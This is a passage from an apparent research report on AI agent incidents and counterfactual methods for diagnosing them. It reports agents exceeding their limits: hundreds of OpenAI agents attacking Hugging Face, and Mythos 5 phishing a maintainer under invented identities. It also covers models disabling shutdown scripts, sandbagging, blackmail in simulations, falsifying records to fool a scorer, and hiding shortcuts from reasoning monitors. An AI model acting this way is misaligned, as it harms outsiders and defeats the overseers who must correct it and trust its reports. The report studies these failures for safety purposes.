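METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a smaller and better documented list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR began the list for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Eighteen of the incidents come from METR's own tests of what models can do, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that asked to remain anonymous. METR excluded tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

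In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone about it. In five, it took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the logs, so routine checks could have caught every incident.

These numbers are no more useful than the X posts for estimating how often failures are directed, because METR was looking for deliberate acts. It also picked the most interesting of more than 100 cases in which a model had cheated on METR's tests. Claude models appear often largely because Anthropic publishes long reports on its new models, and 21 of the incidents came from those reports. The list's strength is that METR had full transcripts of its own tests.

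Transcripts can show behaviour that would almost never occur by chance. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes an agent that accidentally saw the correct answer to a problem and then widened the margin of error around its own answer so that the result would not look "implausibly tight". A random error could have widened or narrowed the margin, or changed something else. The article also notes that METR does not conclude that such agents have coherent long-term goals. They cut corners on hard tasks when supervision is thin, taking forbidden shortcuts to goals they were assigned.

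### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest account of an AI incident so far.

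The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an agent can break into a program through one specified flaw. An agent proves success by submitting a "flag", a piece of data hidden behind the program's defences. According to the instructions, any other method would fail. But because of a mistake by the benchmark's designers, it is impossible to reach the flag through the specified flaw in an estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks.

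From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each intended to work alone. Some agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave one another messages in a software store they all used. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model OpenAI calls "highly persistent" and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public, though OpenAI had turned off its filters against hacking.

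Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. They had also read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained this way. So they set out to fool the scorer, with different groups trying to replace the target programs with easier ones, falsify the records of their own actions, and interfere with the grading. One agent coordinated much of this work and sent out hundreds of assignments.

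The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, as agents sought private data stored there that might reveal how the scorer worked. On 11 July, one agent found a way to read files on the company's servers, and hundreds of others stopped their other work to help. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during that period joined in.

An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 were seeking the scorer's code, information about it or direct access to it. Solutions or records of earlier attempts were sought by 89, and 21 mentioned helping the other agents. These groups overlap because an agent could have several motives. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels carefully, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the messages and the agents' own reasoning support the overall pattern.

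OpenAI's scorer did not read the transcripts, so the agents could have submitted their calculated flags on the first evening and received full marks. Instead, they attacked a company to get around a check that did not exist. The incident therefore involved both a mistake about the scoring and a directed failure. Correcting the mistake might have prevented the attack without changing what the agents were willing to do.

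This failure was almost certainly directed. The agents tried several routes to a passing score and switched between them as each became more or less promising. For instance, the coordinating agent had hoped that Hugging Face's servers might be connected to the target programs. When the agents it sent to look found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, as we would expect if the attack had been a means to something else. The conduct also reappeared after OpenAI replaced the software store on 6 July, which erased an earlier message board. By the end of 8 July, new agents had set up two more, and the agent that founded the main one did not know about the other.

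A misunderstanding about permission does not explain the attack well. In the 10 to 30 transcripts that the investigators checked for this, no agent decided that the attack was part of its task. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside its scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

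A few agents held back. One judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because that would be unethical, but it kept using stolen credentials. A third asked on the message board whether it could email a researcher to request access to some data. Another agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the email was never sent. The investigators' searches found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

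The agents' aims went somewhat beyond their own scores. Some deliberately ran experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks to gather information for the others. One that still had a very large budget reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Many believed that the scorer would fail them whatever they did, so they may have thought they had little to lose. An OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain settings. That training may have made these agents generally willing to help other agents, even to cheat, but the investigators did not study it.

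### Limits on the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They obtained about 1,300 transcripts, and estimate that the agents in them accounted for well over 95% of the message board's activity. They could not run the research model, and the agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse. OpenAI could redact the report and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so Wijk and colleagues had to paraphrase others.

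The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, do most of the reading. They found that it made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it misled them. Two critics quoted by Common Dreams object that everyone known to have examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent, and they want a federal body with the power to compel testimony. METR itself wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

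Evidence for the intrusion itself comes from Hugging Face as well as OpenAI. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had found and contained an autonomous agent in its systems. The evidence about motives, however, comes almost entirely from records that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the message board, so the records lack a useful comparison with agents that received an impossible task and simply gave up.

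### The UK institute's tests

On 28 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that staff had been testing seven models on simulated computer networks, where an agent has to solve a challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. Staff had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

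In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not fully independent, because some agents left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. One agent took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained effort.

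That agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly identified the code as malicious, the agent altered its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. According to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, it also claimed to have included the malicious content by accident. An agent's own explanation is therefore a poor guide to whether it made a mistake.

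AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete the task it was given, and that nobody had told it to deceive anyone. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits. But in other runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still went outside them, so the faulty prompt does not fully explain the behaviour. The failure was almost certainly directed, because each time the agent met an obstacle, it tried a new way to get the same result.

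It is much less certain whether the agent thought the people were real. AISI describes the evidence so far as mixed, and can't yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real or how far it believed it was in a fictional exercise. Telling the agent that the maintainers were real might have been enough to stop it if it thought they were characters in a puzzle, but would probably have achieved little if it already understood that they were real.

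A false belief of this kind did matter in three incidents that Anthropic disclosed a few days earlier. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* reports that in six of these runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations, four times to the same one. According to their prompts, the models had no real internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing company had left the connection open. Defense One (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude acted on the "false belief that all accessible entities were intended to be in-scope".

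According to the AI Incident Database, one of these models broke into a real company's application and stopped once it recognised that the target was real. The case resembles that of the disk-cleaning agent that deletes customer data because of a misleading folder name. The model was competently pursuing an assigned task, and it attacked a real company only because the test's designers had misinformed it. The failure is best classed as systematic, though confidence in this is fairly high for the model that stopped and lower for the others.

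### How directed failures begin and continue

Agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs in the UK tests, which gives an error-incoherence of 0.92 by the 1 − *p* formula, although the agent behind the most serious attempt worked purposefully towards one result. The attack on Hugging Face has a similar pattern. Even if OpenAI started only 20,000 agents, the lowest number that "tens of thousands" allows, at most 6% joined the message board and at most 3.5% took part in the attack. But more than nine in ten of the agents already on the board when the attack took off joined the attack.

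Some of this variation was systematic. An agent was more likely to look for a way to cheat if its task was impossible, and more likely to attack Hugging Face if others were already doing so when it arrived. But a few lucky discoveries had a large effect. One agent found working credentials and, a day later, the way to read the company's files. It posted both, which made them immediately available to agents that would probably never have found either.

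In both July incidents, agents left messages for other agents, so one rare act made further ones more likely. This weakens the hot mess view's reassurance about plans that depend on several runs, which assumes that the runs are independent.

The agents on the message board were also disorganised. They overwrote one another's files, ignored agreed pauses, made confident predictions that soon proved wrong, and sometimes crashed their own runs. One announced that it would take a risky step unless somebody objected, then waited only about 40 seconds. The hot mess theory is right that capable agents can be disorganised over long tasks. But several hundred such agents still got deep into a company's systems in about a day, because enough of them kept working towards the same end and shared what they found.

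In the best documented cases, that end was to pass an assigned test or solve an assigned challenge. There is much less evidence of goals that agents brought to the task. Shaffer Shane and colleagues noticed that coding agents repeatedly deployed code after being told not to, and suggest that the agents may have acquired a goal of coding for its own sake. But an agent that had lost track of the prohibition would do the same, and the posts rarely contain enough of the conversation to tell which explanation is right. The help OpenAI's agents gave each other is a better candidate for such a goal, because the helper sometimes lost its own chance of passing by helping.

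### Warning signs and test conditions

Many observers treated the July incidents as a warning. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, called the attack on Hugging Face a turning point and the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and carried out. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the policy institute IAPS, says policymakers should view the attack as a "clear warning shot". Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

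Others emphasise how the tests were set up. McKerchar (2026), writing for the security company Sophos, considers the Hugging Face breach "more of a containment story than an attacker story", in which familiar security practices still determine the outcome. In the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*, the security expert Junade Ali points out that OpenAI had given an agent built for offensive hacking indirect access to the internet. Willison (2026), a software developer, stresses that the UK institute ran its models with the safety filters off. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt. This is hard to reconcile with Hugging Face detecting the intruder itself, or with a government institute that sells no models making an embarrassing disclosure.

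The test conditions explain much of what happened. The agents could not have attacked anyone without a route to the internet, and the impossible tasks left many of them with no honest way to succeed. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack also ran on an unusually persistent model that OpenAI never meant to release. But an agent given an impossible task can still report that it failed instead of breaking into a company.

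The missing filters explain less than they may seem to. They are mainly meant to stop people from using a model for hacking, and a model without them can still have limits of its own. Anthropic says that the Claude models in its three incidents still had their safety training. AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone, partly because such instructions had not clearly seemed necessary for models trained to behave well.

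Conditions like these also occur outside laboratories. People give agents internet access and often set them tasks that turn out to be impossible. METR believes that most of the 24 incidents it took from public documents happened in real use, and the agents in the X posts that got round blocks were working for ordinary users. But those evasions were small. AISI sees no clear sign that anything like its own incident has happened outside testing, and every sustained attack on outsiders described here began with a hacking exercise. An agent that has spent hours breaking into practice targets would have to change its behaviour much less to attack an outsider than one that manages a calendar.

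AISI is now restricting network access, watching agents as they work, and checking that every task has a solution. These measures address containment, which is only part of the problem. In several of AISI's cases, the attempt failed narrowly because a person was suspicious of the agent's code, and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

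## Testing for an aim by changing the situation

An incident record shows what an agent did in one set of circumstances, and a single act is usually consistent with several causes. Investigators who can rerun the model can learn more with a *counterfactual test*. They list the explanations that fit the act, find a change to the situation for which those explanations predict different behavior, and rerun the model with only that change.

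Suppose the disk-cleaning agent has deleted the customer database, and the operator wants to know why. The table shows four changes the operator could make on a test copy and what each explanation predicts.

| Change | Garbled path (random) | Misread "tmp" folder (systematic) | Shortcut to free space (directed) | Lasting goal of destroying the records (directed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the database | Corrects the path on the next attempt | Clears other folders | Looks for another quick way to free space | Looks for another way to destroy the records |
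| State that the folder holds live data and must stay | Slips as rarely as before | Stops | Stops if it ranks this above the space target | Continues, perhaps less openly |
| Make clearing caches much slower | No effect | No effect | Deletes the database more often | Little effect |
| Store the database on another disk, so that deleting it frees no space | No effect | Still deletes it | Leaves it alone | Still deletes it |

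Separating all four explanations takes more than one change. Clarifying the instruction works well for exposing a lasting goal, but an agent that took a shortcut may then obey just as readily as one that misread the folder name. Removing the benefit distinguishes the shortcut from the misreading.

Comparing how often two models misbehave is less informative than comparing how each responds to a change in its situation. If a new model resists shutdown less than an old one, it may care less about staying on, or it may be more reluctant to interfere with anything people have set up. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins et al., 2026) suggests comparing how often each model interferes when doing so would change the outcome with how often it interferes when it would not.

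### Models that disabled a shutdown script

The best-known dispute of this kind began in 2025, when Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models easy maths problems. Partway through, Palisade warned them that requesting the next problem would shut down the computer. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs, for example by rewriting its script, and continued with the problems.

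Palisade then told the models to allow the shutdown even if they had not finished. Some still resisted, including OpenAI's codex-mini, which did so in 47% of runs. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises a later version of the experiment with thirteen models. Without an instruction to allow shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. Adding the instruction cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt put shutdown above any other instruction.

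Researchers at Google DeepMind built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. They counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even saving answers or looking at the script.

| Version | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Prompt says a shutdown message may come and to comply | 84% |
| Prompt says shutdown takes priority over the problems, and explains how to comply | 100% |
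| Same, but the model will be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The clarified prompts also ended all resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each. The DeepMind researchers concluded that it had been unclear to the models which of two instructions mattered more. Gemini's written reasoning also often raised the possibility that getting past the shutdown was the real puzzle.

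The clarified prompt changed two things at once. It set the priority, and it told the model to keep requesting problems. The researchers added the second instruction because Gemini sometimes did nothing, apparently treating inaction as the way to accept a shutdown. Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well, even when DeepMind tried them in its version of the test, so the exact wording matters a good deal.

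The results are strong evidence against a survival drive that overrides clear instructions, but they do not rule out a weaker one. When Palisade warned models that they would never run again, resistance rose in every model it tested. DeepMind's similar warning had no effect once the prompt made the priority clear. A mild preference for staying on might show only when the instructions leave the model some choice. Palisade cautioned that its warning was unrealistic and that the models had probably recognised it as fiction.

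Some researchers replied that DeepMind had explained the behaviour without making it less worrying. The argument that AI will seek power requires only a task that a shutdown would interrupt, not a survival instinct. A model that disables a shutdown script to complete a maths quiz fits that argument, and a new copy could reach the same conclusion on the next task even if no goal carries over between tasks.

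The DeepMind side answered that if a goal comes from the prompt, people can limit it in the prompt. The disagreement is about whether people can state the necessary limits in advance. For example, an instruction to accept shutdown doesn't prohibit an agent from locking out an administrator. Plain instructions also fail in other settings. A table in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) shows that reward hacking stayed at 80% when the prompt included a request not to cheat, and rose to 95% when the prompt asked for methods the designer had probably intended.

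Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but thinks this is poor evidence that future systems would resist when their actions threatened a catastrophe. The maths test was a single task with nothing harmful in it, and most of the remaining resistance came from one model. These points limit what the experiments can support, but the experiments are still good evidence that several capable models would put an assigned task ahead of a shutdown when nobody had told them which came first.

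### Weighing three explanations

Bayes' rule shows how much the clarified prompt should change someone's mind about three explanations for the original resistance. Under *confusion*, the model wrongly believes that its user wants it to get round the shutdown, so the failure is systematic. Under *task pursuit*, it understands that the user wants it to stop but gives more weight to finishing the task. Under *self-preservation*, it acts to stay on. Task pursuit and self-preservation are directed failures.

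Start by giving each explanation a probability of one third. Then assume how likely each makes the observed result, that clarifying the priority ends the resistance. Confusion gets 0.9, because the new prompt removes the false belief. Task pursuit gets 0.7, because a model that works hard at its instructions will usually accept a clear ranking of them. Self-preservation gets 0.1. The new probability of each explanation is

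Pr(explanation | result) = Pr(result | explanation) × Pr(explanation) / Pr(result)

Since the starting probabilities are equal, each new one is its likelihood divided by the sum of all three, 1.7.

| Explanation | Before | Assumed likelihood | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion | 33% | 0.9 | 53% |
| Task pursuit | 33% | 0.7 | 41% |
| Self-preservation | 33% | 0.1 | 6% |

Self-preservation has become unlikely, but the odds between confusion and task pursuit have moved only from 1:1 to 9:7. The calculation treats all 1,000 runs as one result because they share the same wording. The runs measure the rate accurately, but multiplying the likelihoods 1,000 times would count one debatable assumption as 1,000 independent facts.

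The answer also depends on what self-preservation means. A model with a weak survival drive might well follow a clear instruction anyway, so the probability of seeing it comply could be 0.5. Self-preservation would then still have a 24% probability of being the explanation.

To separate confusion from task pursuit, an experimenter could reuse the unclear prompt but remove the benefit of continuing, for example by telling the model that another program has already solved the remaining problems and will submit the solutions whatever happens. A model that resisted in order to finish would no longer have a reason to resist, but one that mistook the shutdown for a puzzle still would. Suppose resistance would end with probability 0.3 under confusion, 0.9 under task pursuit and 0.1 under self-preservation, and that this result is independent of the earlier one under each explanation. If resistance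 ends, the probability of task pursuit rises to 69% and that of confusion falls to 30%. If it continues, confusion rises to 80% and task pursuit falls to 9%.

Another way to tell a confused model from one that is pursuing its task regardless of what its user wants is to ask a copy of the model, in the same situation, what the user would want. A confused model should answer wrongly, while the other may answer correctly and still resist.

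### Rerunning a real attack

AISI used this method on its July 2026 incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. The model had called the people it targeted "personas", so it might have attacked them only because it thought they were part of the exercise.

Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. They inserted as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that the model was on the real internet. The model then continued for up to 50 turns, while a simulator supplied the responses so that nothing reached the internet. They separately asked the model whether an attack would harm a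 real person and whether it was within scope.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would do real harm and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the investigators also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs.

The model continued the attack even when the summary corrected its apparent mistake about the maintainer, which strongly suggests that it was pursuing its task rather than simply confused. The explicit prohibition stopped the attack in 22 of 25 runs, which shows that the model was not determined to attack regardless of instructions.

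One complication is that a model may be able to state a fact when asked but fail to use it during a task. The edited summary also still described the attack the model had been preparing, so it contained contradictory information. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", accepting bad arguments that the target was simulated because they allowed it to continue. That would make confusion and task pursuit harder to distinguish, since the model's pursuit of the task would be causing its false belief.

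Models other than Mythos 5 also showed the gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm. But when the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

### Model incrimination

In *Model Incrimination* (2026), researchers try to turn such tests into a general method for a subject they now call "model forensics". They use six environments in which models behave in worrying ways. Investigators first read the model's written reasoning to collect possible explanations, then edit the environment to test them. Because nobody knows the true cause of the behavior, the researchers rely on agreement among several independent experiments.

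*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay by the same team, describes one case involving Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model had to add an automatic check to a software library and then save its work. The library already contained many errors, so the new check blocked the save. In 13% of runs, Kimi bypassed the check, against its instructions, instead of fixing the errors.

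The team suspected that Kimi was avoiding effort. As they expected if this was true, Kimi took the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix. If Kimi had honestly thought it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have recommended this when asked about the situation as an outsider, but it never did. The team also let Kimi choose a narrow review that would miss the shortcut, and Kimi was no more likely to choose one after cheating. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* therefore concludes that the laziness was real but that there was no substantial evidence of misalignment.

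That verdict depends on the team's definition, under which a bad act is misaligned only if the model knew it was violating the user's intent. Kimi's shortcut was a directed failure by the definition used for the disk-cleaning agent, whether or not Kimi knew this, because the model chose it to reach an assigned end with less work. The team acknowledges that the absence of a cover-up is also weak evidence, since Kimi may have realised it was being tested or not understood the choice of reviews.

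The table adds some results from the team's related case studies.

| Behaviour | Change that made a difference | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 warned investors that a company's main client used its product for mass surveillance | Removing the ethically troubling content cut warnings from 65% of runs to 35% | Mainly ethical concern, with several smaller motives |
| DeepSeek-R1 hid that an earlier copy of itself had tampered with an exam | Naming a human developer as the tamperer cut concealment from 46.9% to 7.4% | Wanting to be consistent with the earlier copy |
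| DeepSeek-R1 failed an arithmetic exam on purpose | Making clear that nobody wanted it to fail largely ended this | Confusion about what the user wanted |

*Model Incrimination* also reports that reward hacking is strategic in frontier models but not in weaker ones. If that holds up, cheating by more capable models will more often be directed.

The cases also show that changing one factor alone can mislead, because stronger motives can make that factor look irrelevant. In *Why did my model do that*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues found that moving the surveillance company from Myanmar to Sweden made little difference to how often Kimi warned investors. After they removed several stronger motives, the same change cut warnings from 19% to 3%.

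An edit can also change more than its designer intended. In another test, described as an exam, Kimi K2 Thinking was supposed to guess a secret number but often read it from a file. When the team described the test as a casual game instead, cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5%. But the model's reasoning suggested that the new description also led it to look for a hidden trick, which probably increased cheating. The exam description may therefore have contributed more to the cheating than the 20-point drop implies.

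Nearly all investigations so far have found a fairly innocent explanation. This may be because current models seldom scheme, but it also means researchers have had little chance to learn whether the method would catch one that did. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes building pairs of models that commit the same bad act, one knowingly and one by mistake, to see whether investigators can tell them apart.

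### Whether o3 was only confused

In the arithmetic exam, the model finds a document stating that if it scores above 50%, its developers will not deploy it and will remove its knowledge of arithmetic. Some models then get questions wrong on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The exam led to a dispute that shows how much an innocent explanation can account for.

DeepSeek-R1 often took the document as an instruction to do badly. It still sandbagged in 50 of 143 runs with an added sentence saying that the developers wanted an accurate picture of its abilities. Two more thorough edits reduced sandbagging much more. One removed a confusing line about deployment from the prompt and marked the warning as a note for developers. The other moved the warning into a log of deleted text, so the model still learned what a high score would lead to, but also learned that nobody had meant it to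 see this. Both edits also worked on o3, and the team wrote that confusion almost entirely explained the sandbagging of both models.

A researcher who had worked on earlier tests of o3 objected that in those tests, o3 underperformed when a high score threatened its deployment or abilities, but not when it had other consequences. The team replied that the prompt also mentioned deployment, so only that kind of consequence would make the instructions conflict. The researcher then produced results from prompts that did not mention deployment, with 200 runs per condition. In many of these results, o3 still underperformed only when its deployment or abilities were at stake.

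The team agreed that this answered its objection, and said its original conclusion about o3 had been too strong. The two sides still disagreed about the edits. The critic argued that enough changes to the prompt would probably stop even a model trained to sandbag, so stopping the behaviour does not rule out sandbagging. The team answered that it had designed its edits to reduce confusion, developed them on R1 and applied them to o3 unchanged.

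The critic has the better case on o3. If an edit stops a behaviour, whatever the edit changed was contributing to it, but something else may have been contributing too. Confusion alone would not easily explain why o3 responded to some consequences and ignored others, so at least part of its sandbagging was probably directed. The critic did not go further and argue that o3 wanted to preserve itself.

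### Blackmail with clearer instructions

Because clarified prompts had succeeded in the shutdown test, independent researchers tried them on Anthropic's simulated-office scenarios, in which models had blackmailed an executive or leaked documents. They reran these two scenarios, and a third in which a model can let a person die, with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok 4.1. For each set of instructions, each model went through every scenario ten times with each of four assigned goals and ten times with no assigned goal, for a total of 150 runs.

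Repeated warnings not to harm people and threats of shutdown had little effect. Telling the models that they were in a test reduced harm only slightly. An explicit ranking of goals worked better, and each of three increasingly specific versions improved on the last. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 never misbehaved, even with the original instructions. With no failures in 150 independent runs, a model's true failure rate is probably below about 2%, but repeated runs of a few scenarios are weak evidence about other situations.

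Gemini 3 Pro behaved worst. It treated the scenarios as puzzles and found excuses for harmful acts, and its rate of such acts fell sharply only after the researchers added instructions against those excuses. The added instructions are useful for preventing the behaviour, but their effect is poor evidence that unclear instructions caused it, because they could stop either a confused model or one that was deliberately pursuing a goal.

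Small details of a prompt can also encourage blackmail. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.1 resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs when the prompt told it to consider what its situation meant for its ability to pursue its goals, and in 18% of runs when that instruction was removed.

### When the act would achieve nothing

The most direct test for an aim is to make the unwanted act useless. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues independently varied 12 features, including whether the act was useful, across 11 environments and 23 models in 628,653 runs. The misbehaviour was often mild, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the AI.

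When giving a model a goal, or putting its goal in conflict with people's, had a clear effect, it was the expected effect in 92% of cases. But whether the act would succeed made little difference. The researchers consider this some evidence that the models were responding more to the drama of the situation than to the results of their actions.

This is only moderate evidence against the view that the misbehaviour was strongly directed, because the prompts often discussed conflicts and threats over several paragraphs, while the clues about whether an act would work tended to be subtle. A model that missed the clue would behave the same way in both versions even if its behaviour was aimed entirely at the outcome.

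### Recognised tests, chosen edits and rare acts

A model that recognises a test may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks the situation isn't real. AISI also ran 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether models would attack outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, so Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was real. GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, though it stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning made-up results.

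Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues found that adding a conflict over goals to a scenario made some Claude models more likely to mention that they might be in a test. If a model's behaviour changes after such an edit, the cause may be the conflict or the model's suspicion that it was being tested.

Experimenters also choose which edits to try and which to report. If 20 edits have no real effect and each has a 5% chance of seeming to have one, the chance that at least one seems to have an effect is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

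A less obvious problem arises when misbehaviour is so rare that experimenters must adjust a scenario to produce any. Suppose they start with a threat to replace the model, rewrite the story until the model misbehaves, then remove the threat and find that misbehaviour declines. It might have declined after almost any change, because they chose wording that worked with everything else in place. To reduce this problem, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues tested each adjustment on random combinations of features and models, and published their main questions and planned analysis in advance.

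Rare acts take many runs to test even without such adjustments. If the disk-cleaning agent takes its shortcut in 1.5% of runs, testers need to see no deletions in about 200 runs of an edited version before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If the edit only halves the rate, they need roughly 3,100 runs of each version for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

AISI avoided this problem by restarting Mythos 5 just before the attack, a point from which the otherwise rare behaviour was common. This method shows why the model continued, but reveals much less about why it chose that route. It also requires a saved record of the situation and, unlike the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, the ability to run the model.

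## What written reasoning and internal states add

An investigator who reruns a model with one change must first guess what aims the model might have. The reasoning that most capable models write out before they act, called a *chain of thought*, can help with this, as can the numbers a model computes as it reads and writes, which developers can record.

### A plan on the page

Suppose that just before the deletion, the disk-cleaning agent wrote that the largest folder was the live customer database and that removing it would meet the target with one command. That line rules out a garbled path or a misread folder name as the cause, because the agent had identified the database correctly.

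A written plan is good evidence of purpose if it comes before the act and predicts details that would otherwise be surprising. Gemini 3.1 Pro's plan to sabotage a training job without alerting the team is an example. Without the plan, an engineer might have mistaken the planted file of zeros for ordinary data corruption.

An explanation written after the act is much weaker evidence, since a model can produce a plausible excuse as easily as a true account. Even a plan written beforehand may not cause the act. To check, the investigator can change the target in the plan to the caches and let the agent continue from there. If the agent still deletes the database, something other than the written plan caused the deletion.

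*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers monitor written reasoning for signs that a system intends to misbehave, alongside other safety methods. It warns that some misbehaviour would escape notice, and that developers' decisions could make the reasoning less informative.

### When no plan appears

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Over the run, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent. But features of the solutions that usually indicate reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

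If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, say from 100 to 126, the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46, while the mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though the behaviour got worse.

In a comparable run where the scorer could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. That is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, though it comes from one comparison between small runs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

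The figures also show how much an investigator can infer when the written reasoning doesn't mention a shortcut. Suppose a failure is equally likely to be a deliberate shortcut or an honest mistake, and that the reasoning never mentions a shortcut when the mistake is honest. Finding no mention would then have lowered the probability of a deliberate shortcut from 50% to about 10% (0.112/1.112) at the start of the run, but only to about 27% (0.364/1.364) by the end.

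If a model could have worked something out without writing it down, its absence from the written reasoning is also weak evidence that the model didn't do so. The evidence is stronger when the task is too hard to do without writing. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so the absence of written reasoning now rules out less than it used to. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening faster than expected.

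Choosing the largest folder on a disk takes almost no reasoning, so the disk-cleaning agent could easily take that shortcut without writing anything about it. The attack on Hugging Face would have been harder to carry out without a written record, because hundreds of agents had to coordinate over several days and did so in writing.

A model that can hide its reasoning may still not do so. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote out its plan to sabotage the training job. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) points out that this model is better at controlling the content of its reasoning than any current model, which nobody knew at its release because the relevant test did not yet exist.

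### Features that drive bad answers

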